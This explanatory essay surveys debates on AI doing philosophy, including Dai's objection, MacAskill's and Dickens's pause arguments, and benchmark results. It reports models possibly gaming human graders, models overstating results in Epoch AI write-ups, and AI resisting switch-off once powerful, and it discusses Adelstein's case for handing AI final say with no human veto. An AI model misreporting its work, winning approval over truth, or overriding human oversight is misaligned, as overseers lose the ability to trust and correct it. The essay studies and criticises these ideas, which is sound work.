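The most modest proposal treats AI as a research assistant. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, compare its likely effect on philosophy to that of writing. Some of the tools they describe would suggest papers and objections, keep encyclopedias up to date, or map which positions support or contradict one another. Others would answer as a Platonist might, translate arguments into formal logic, or work out which sets of claims are consistent. Human philosophers could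 check much of this output, but progress would still depend on how well they judge what they read.

An obedient AI adviser would do more of the thinking. In an online discussion with Wei Dai, a philosopher who had moved into AI safety expected aligned AI to accept correction from its users and to have no philosophical views of its own that it wants to act on. People could ask it about population ethics and get every position, the most serious objections to each, the replies, and the objections to the replies, then draw their own conclusions. The philosopher thought progress had been slow because each person spends a career working out one small part of these arguments, and later philosophers can't rely on that work because it may contain mistakes.

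A third proposal is to hand AI the decisions as well, so that it works out what a good future contains and then acts on its answer. Coherent Extrapolated Volition was an early version of this.

Dai wants people, preferably enhanced ones, to solve metaphilosophy first. They could then build reliable philosophical reasoning into an AI, or test an AI for it, and trust answers they couldn't check individually.

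### Dai's objection

Dai thinks the other proposals are very risky because of how developers train AI. Developers have a model attempt many tasks and reward its good attempts. This works best when a computer can check whether an attempt is good. For example, it can run tests on a program or check every line of a formal proof.

Philosophy has no way of checking answers that everyone accepts, so developers would have to rely on people's judgment, and people disagree about what good philosophy is. A commenter on Dai's essay *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands* imagined a model trained to do "exquisite philosophy" that wrote everything in the style of Jacques Derrida, a French philosopher whom many logicians find unreadable. Logicians and Derrida's admirers would grade its work very differently.

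Rewarding a model for answers that people approve of teaches it to win approval. It can do that by being right, but Dai suspects that gaming human judgment may be easier than making real progress. Suppose a model produces 10 sound arguments and 90 unsound ones, and graders approve nine of each. Half of the approved arguments are then unsound. If further training makes the unsound arguments twice as likely to be approved, two-thirds of the approved arguments are unsound, and the graders see only that the model has become more convincing.

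Meanwhile, AI would keep improving in science and engineering, where results can be checked. New technology would create urgent decisions that depend on philosophy. Dai imagines a superintelligence that sincerely wants to serve its user and must quickly decide which alliances to join, how to respond to threats and how to treat other AI systems. The user may be bad at philosophy, and the AI may be unable to predict what the user would think after a century of reflection. The AI could then waste most of the future's value without anyone intending harm.

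One commenter asked why Dai singled out philosophy, since an AI might also propose economic policies that look good but are bad. Dai answered that humanity can probably recover from bad economic policies. The commenter also expected people to notice if an AI was incompetent at philosophy, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at math. But philosophy has no equivalent of a failed proof to show that an AI's work is a little worse than it sounds.

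The objection assumes that philosophy is unlike the subjects AI is mastering. The philosopher Timothy Williamson denies this, arguing that philosophy is a science that differs from the others no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, methods that automate the sciences may work on philosophy too. But Dai points out that mathematics and science have at least rough formal accounts of ideal reasoning, and nobody has a comparable account for philosophy. For science he cites Solomonoff induction, a prediction rule that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter programs.

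Michael Dickens, who writes about risks from AI, thinks philosophy is hard almost by definition, because once people know how to study a problem they stop calling it philosophy. Physics and logic left the field that way. This makes Dai's own proposal look daunting too. One critic worried that Dai had set a goal too broad for anyone to reach, and that people might use the lack of a solution to justify a pause with very large downsides.

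### MacAskill's reply

Dai raised these concerns with William MacAskill on the Effective Altruism Forum after MacAskill called for more work on making the arrival of advanced AI go well. Dai doubted that anyone could solve some of the problems without a pause lasting decades. Protecting AI welfare may require an understanding of consciousness, and defending people against AI persuasion may require metaphilosophy. He also feared that a movement devoted to these problems would grow attached to its solutions and make it harder to build support for a pause.

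MacAskill didn't see why the goal should be to solve the problems completely, and asked instead how much good each effort would do. He favored slowing AI down, especially a pause once it reaches human level, but expected the early months to matter most. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the time available, extending the critical period from six months to a year is worth as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier. He suspected that returns actually diminish even faster. He also proposed preparing AI to work on these problems months earlier than it otherwise would, and arranging for leaders to listen to the results.

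Dai replied that longer pauses can have increasing returns when several problems all need solving. He gave the example f(x) = 1 − 1/2<sup>1 + x/10</sup>, where x is the length of a pause in years and f(x) is the chance of solving one problem. The chance of solving four independent problems is then f(x)<sup>4</sup>.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
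| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds half as much as the first to the chance of solving a single problem, but slightly more than the first to the chance of solving all four. These numbers support Dai's view only if failing at one problem would ruin most of the future. If solving two of the four would secure half of the value, MacAskill's view describes the situation better. Dai added that enhanced people might grow up during a long pause and speed up the work.

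They also disagreed about using AI's answers. Dai asked what would happen if leaders couldn't or shouldn't trust them. Another participant outlined a possible defense of trusting the answers and asked whether MacAskill held it. The defense was that if AI matches the best human philosophers on today's questions, it may be no more likely than they are to go wrong on new ones, and that those philosophers won't be in charge anyway. On this view, Anthropic's model Claude already reasons better about philosophy than the US president or the general public. Dai pointed out that AI systems could give different people very different answers, and wondered what answers Elon Musk gets from his model, Grok.

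When the participant asked Dai what he would do if no pause were possible, Dai put good strategic advice from AI above good philosophy. He would first ask the AI what questions he should ask it. He also conceded that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science and technology, because scientists have to wait for experiments. This weakens the worry that philosophy will fall behind for lack of time. But it doesn't ease the worry about reliability, because the experiments that slow scientists down also correct their mistakes.

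### Handing over the decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that morally reflective AIs should have the final say instead of people. He thinks AI could become wiser, faster and more virtuous than any human, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution didn't. He doesn't think good advice from AI would be enough. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it, and he expects them to ignore an AI that told them to take wild animal suffering seriously.

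He compares three futures. In the first and best, somebody directs the universe's resources according to the correct values. In the second, somebody directs them according to a compromise among reasonable moral theories. In the third, which he expects if humans stay in charge, nobody directs them toward any particular values. He guesses that the second future has less than a tenth of the value of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the value of the second.

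If the best future is worth 100 points, the undirected one is worth less than 1. A handover with only a 5% chance of the best future would be worth at least 5 points if no outcome could be worth less than 0. But an AI with a mistaken moral theory might fill galaxies with suffering. If that outcome is worth −100 and also has a 5% chance, the two cancel out, and handing over is no better than leaving humans in charge. Adelstein's argument therefore works only if AI is considerably more likely to find the right values than to act on terrible ones.

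Adelstein accepts that nobody should hand control to an AI yet. Before that happens, he wants strong evidence that the AI is aligned, has stable preferences and changes its values only for good reasons. He also wants philosophers to judge it better at philosophy than the best humans, and the AI to have already done well at something less important, such as running a company. If the handover comes early, he wants a legal process for taking power back.

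Critics will say that letting AI decide disenfranchises humanity. Adelstein replies that digital minds may one day vastly outnumber people, so keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings. Humans could keep the solar system while AI decided about the rest of space. One reader objected that governments and companies can rewrite their AI systems, and could mass-produce digital voters to win any election.

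Adelstein also opposes leaving humans a veto, which he compares to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Deferring to Carlsen makes sense because he has won thousands of games that anyone can look up. An AI philosopher would have no such record on questions of value, so people would be giving up the veto before they knew whether its judgment was better than theirs.

In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, and suggests two ways to improve them.

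One proposal is to improve AI systems' philosophy in stages. People can often recognize better philosophy than they can write, so human philosophers would grade AI systems until some were slightly better than themselves. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. An error at any step would affect the later ones. If each step had a 95% chance of rewarding real improvement, all ten of the first ten steps would succeed only about 60% of the time. Dickens's doubts about judging philosophy apply most to the later steps. He writes that experts can tell Kant was better than an undergraduate, but questions whether they can tell if Kant was better than Hume. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for the research group Forethought, was also skeptical that AI systems could grade one another well enough.

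The other method comes from Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on embryo selection. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would see which did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask it the questions whose answers nobody can check. This would eliminate many bad habits of thought. But two systems could make identical predictions about every experiment and still disagree about whether creating happy people is good. Adelstein recognizes that right answers in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He would combine the methods and trust AI most where different approaches agree.

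### Dickens's argument for a pause

Dickens thinks that neither research now nor AI labor later is likely to settle these questions in time. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, he considers the dangers that would remain after developers solved alignment, such as mistreating digital minds or getting ethics wrong. Philosophers have made very little progress on some similar problems in 300 years, and he doesn't expect much in the next ten. Most research addresses one problem at a time, but a mistake about any of them could be catastrophic.

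He then considers building human-level AI and having it answer the philosophical questions. He expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so without a pause it would design its own far more capable successors before it had finished the philosophy. Finishing in the short period before AI takes control would be possible only if the problems were much easier than they look.

Even if a superintelligence could solve philosophy by itself, it would still have to act on its solution. Dickens notes that nearly all moral philosophers condemn factory farming, yet it continues. An AI that does what people want might find the correct ethics and then help people ignore it. He says almost nobody is working on AI that would do what is right in such cases.

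Dickens concludes that a pause is the best option, though he has doubts about that too. Governments may not agree to one. People may also waste it, since most care little about AI welfare or wild animals, and an aligned superintelligence might do better than they would. One commenter thought Dickens had made his list look harder than it is, because several items, such as preventing misuse, are governance problems that people know how to work on. That leaves moral error and AI consciousness, the questions that supporters of deferral most want to postpone.

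Dai's essay *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* adds a political reason for pessimism. Even if somebody solved an obscure problem, developers would be unlikely to build the solution into their systems until decision-makers understood the problem. Dai has complained that AI companies' alignment teams have almost no professional philosophers, which he compared to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. That has started to change, and Philosophy Now's *News* (2026) reported a "jobs bonanza" as AI companies recruited philosophers.

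### How good AI is at philosophy

Researchers can measure how well AI judges philosophical arguments by comparing its ratings with experts' ratings. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and other fields. Experts rated each critique, and the researchers checked how often a model ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, counting large mistakes more heavily. Lower scores are better. Random guessing scored 0.173, GPT-4o (2024) scored 0.146, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 0.080.

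Newer models were therefore much better judges. But letting a model reason at length before answering, which has helped greatly in mathematics, made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where they can verify answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over. This fits Dai's objection well.

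One of the models' mistakes illustrates the danger. A joke argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". That is wrong, because the premise only describes what she believes. The moral claim comes in with the second premise. Three experts gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it devastating.

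The scores are limited partly because one person supplied most of the ratings. Models also wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, while the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, so a model could score well partly by identifying who wrote each critique.

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether AI can improve a definition by criticizing it. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample to a simple definition, such as "A game is an activity done for fun", another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated. Some counterexamples were good. All five human judges (Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students) accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player who isn't having fun. But on average they accepted only 32% of a sample of 60 counterexamples, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60%.

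When three companies' models took turns for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds, according to Opus, and the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%, so the models kept fixing problems that weren't there. Drucker and Mahowald didn't test how human philosophers would do over 50 rounds, and two of the three models in that experiment were already old. Pairs of human judges agreed on only 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, so even in this small exercise there was no clear standard to train a model on.

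Dickens tested Claude on formal philosophy, which ought to suit AI better, by asking it for new impossibility theorems in ethics like the one Arrhenius proved. He found two of its three theorems uninteresting and the conclusion of the third obvious. A commenter noticed that one proof never used an axiom it introduced, and suggested that models learn from huge amounts of bad philosophical reasoning on the internet but comparatively little bad mathematics.

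These tests used models from 2025 or were small and informal, and AI has improved a great deal since. Better evidence may come soon from the first *AI Philosophy Competition*, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organized. It closed to entries in October 2026, and results are due at the end of January. The rules require AI to have written most of each essay, and the judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) cautions that the panel leans toward technical areas, where AI may do better. Entrants may also guide their models, so a winning essay will partly reflect a person's judgment about what to submit.

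Readers may find it hard to trust even very good AI philosophy. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) that expert authorship is evidence that a text deserves attention. A reader there described struggling with difficult passages by Claude and having no confidence that they made sense. With human authors, the reader had always assumed that the effort would pay off. If AI surpasses human philosophers, they may have trouble telling its best work from its nonsense.

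### What the mathematical proofs show

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December, Anthropic posted a paper in which Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

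These proofs show that AI can find arguments that the best human experts had failed to find for generations. They make it hard to argue that AI only recombines what people have already worked out. They should also raise our expectations of AI in the parts of philosophy that consist of proofs, including population ethics and decision theory, where it could prove which principles conflict.

As with Arrhenius's proof, people would still have to decide which principle to give up. Software checked Claude's work on prime numbers, but no such check would exist for the moral premises of a 17-million-line argument for replacing humanity with digital minds. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis in 2025 as an example of a question that is unlike philosophy.

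In July 2026, Matthew Braham asked in a comment on Daily Nous whether an AI's solution to the Riemann hypothesis would be worth reading and, by analogy, whether a convincing AI explanation of consciousness would be. Both surely would be. But readers would have little reason to believe the explanation of consciousness except that they found it convincing, whereas they could believe the mathematical result without finding the solution itself convincing.

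AI is also weaker at open-ended work in fields where results are easier to check than in philosophy. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which Epoch AI could tell by measuring the gain. A philosopher would have no such measurement to check an AI's essay on consciousness against.

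In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, so the gap may widen even while AI gets better at both. If it does, people who defer philosophical questions would have more powerful technology each year but relatively less help from AI in deciding how to use it.

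### Enhanced people and AI compared

The table compares future enhanced people with AI systems that developers could build in the next few years.

| | Enhanced people | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | First answers 36 to 61 years after a program starts | Can start now and work around the clock |
| Cost | Perhaps $200 million to $1 billion for the technique, then decades of upbringing and salaries | Very high to develop, low for each further question |
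| Checkability | Others can question them but can't rerun their thinking | Researchers can repeat a question thousands of times, but no test confirms the answer |
| Copying and correction | Nobody can copy or reset a person | Easy to copy and retrain, so one error can spread everywhere |
| Starting values | Human motives, perhaps with side effects from enhancement | Values learned from human writing and training, possibly only on the surface |
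| Risk of manipulation | Could out-argue other people, but would be few at first | Training may reward persuasion, and one system can talk to millions of people |
| Legitimacy | Could hold office as citizens, though others may dispute how they were chosen | No accepted claim to govern, and companies choose its values |
| Reversibility | Voters can remove them, but nobody can undo their genes | People can switch it off or retrain it until it has the power to prevent them |

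AI has clear advantages in speed, cost, and the ability to repeat an experiment. Human philosophers' verdicts on moral dilemmas change with the order of the cases. Researchers could give fresh copies of a model the same dilemmas in every order and reject models whose verdicts change. This inexpensive test would remove some unreliable models, but it wouldn't catch a model with a consistent bias, which would give the same wrong answer every time.

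The main advantage of enhanced people over AI is their starting values, if modest changes to a human being leave human concerns in place. Beren Millidge disputes this. The choice between enhanced people and AI also depends on what each would be allowed to do. An AI that only suggests objections needs hardly any legitimacy, but a person or machine that decides the fate of the galaxies needs a great deal.

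Enhanced people and AI would probably also make different mistakes, so each could be a useful check on the other. A person has a body, a childhood and something at stake, while a language model has been trained on far more text than any person could read.

### Mixed plans

One plan is to pause AI at roughly its present level, use it to do philosophy during the pause, and have enhanced people check the results when they grow up. Under this plan, MacAskill's preference for a pause at human level and Dai's for a pause with enhancement are fairly similar, although MacAskill expects most of the benefit to come from a much shorter pause. If the pause began today, philosophers would have an assistant that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, so they would lose less than if it had begun a few years ago.

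During the wait, AI could prove more impossibility theorems, search for inconsistencies and set out the arguments on each question. Philosophers could also try to find out when AI's judgment is reliable. If they succeeded, humanity might no longer need the enhanced people. Otherwise, the enhanced people would at least start with a much better understanding of the questions.

Having enhanced people check the AI's answers later would be most useful if their judgment were independent. If AI and enhanced people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, an answer that both give is right 94% of the time. But children born during the pause would grow up with AI tutors and read AI-written philosophy. If they adopted the AI's answer half of the time and judged independently otherwise, an answer that both gave would be right only 86% of the time,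 not much better than the AI's 80% alone.

A program could reduce this problem by having some enhanced people reach their own conclusions before they see the AI's. It could also educate a few of them mostly without AI, though parents might not want that for their children. Unenhanced philosophers could start the same kind of check now. They could write down their views, read the AI's arguments, and record which arguments changed their minds and whether the change lasted after they heard the best replies.

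The pause would be the weakest part of this plan. Even the fastest genetic program would take 26 years to produce enhanced adults. If the pause had a 1% risk of collapsing each year, it would have a 77% chance of lasting that long, and a 3% yearly risk would lower that chance to 45%. Stopping at human-level AI might push the yearly risk toward 3%, because anyone who broke the agreement would already have capable AIs to help with their research. Dickens therefore thinks that people who favor using human-level AI first should prepare for a pause now, so that it can begin before AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

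Some of the benefits don't depend on a long pause. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, proposes delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Governments could also act on AI advice only where they can undo the result. For example, if an AI recommended modest legal protections for AI systems, a government could grant them and repeal them later if the AI's argument turned out to be bad.

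The choice of a superintelligence's values would fit this rule only if the system accepted correction from later thinkers, enhanced or not. They could then check the choice decades afterward, but the developer would already need to have solved enough of alignment to be sure that the system would still accept correction then.
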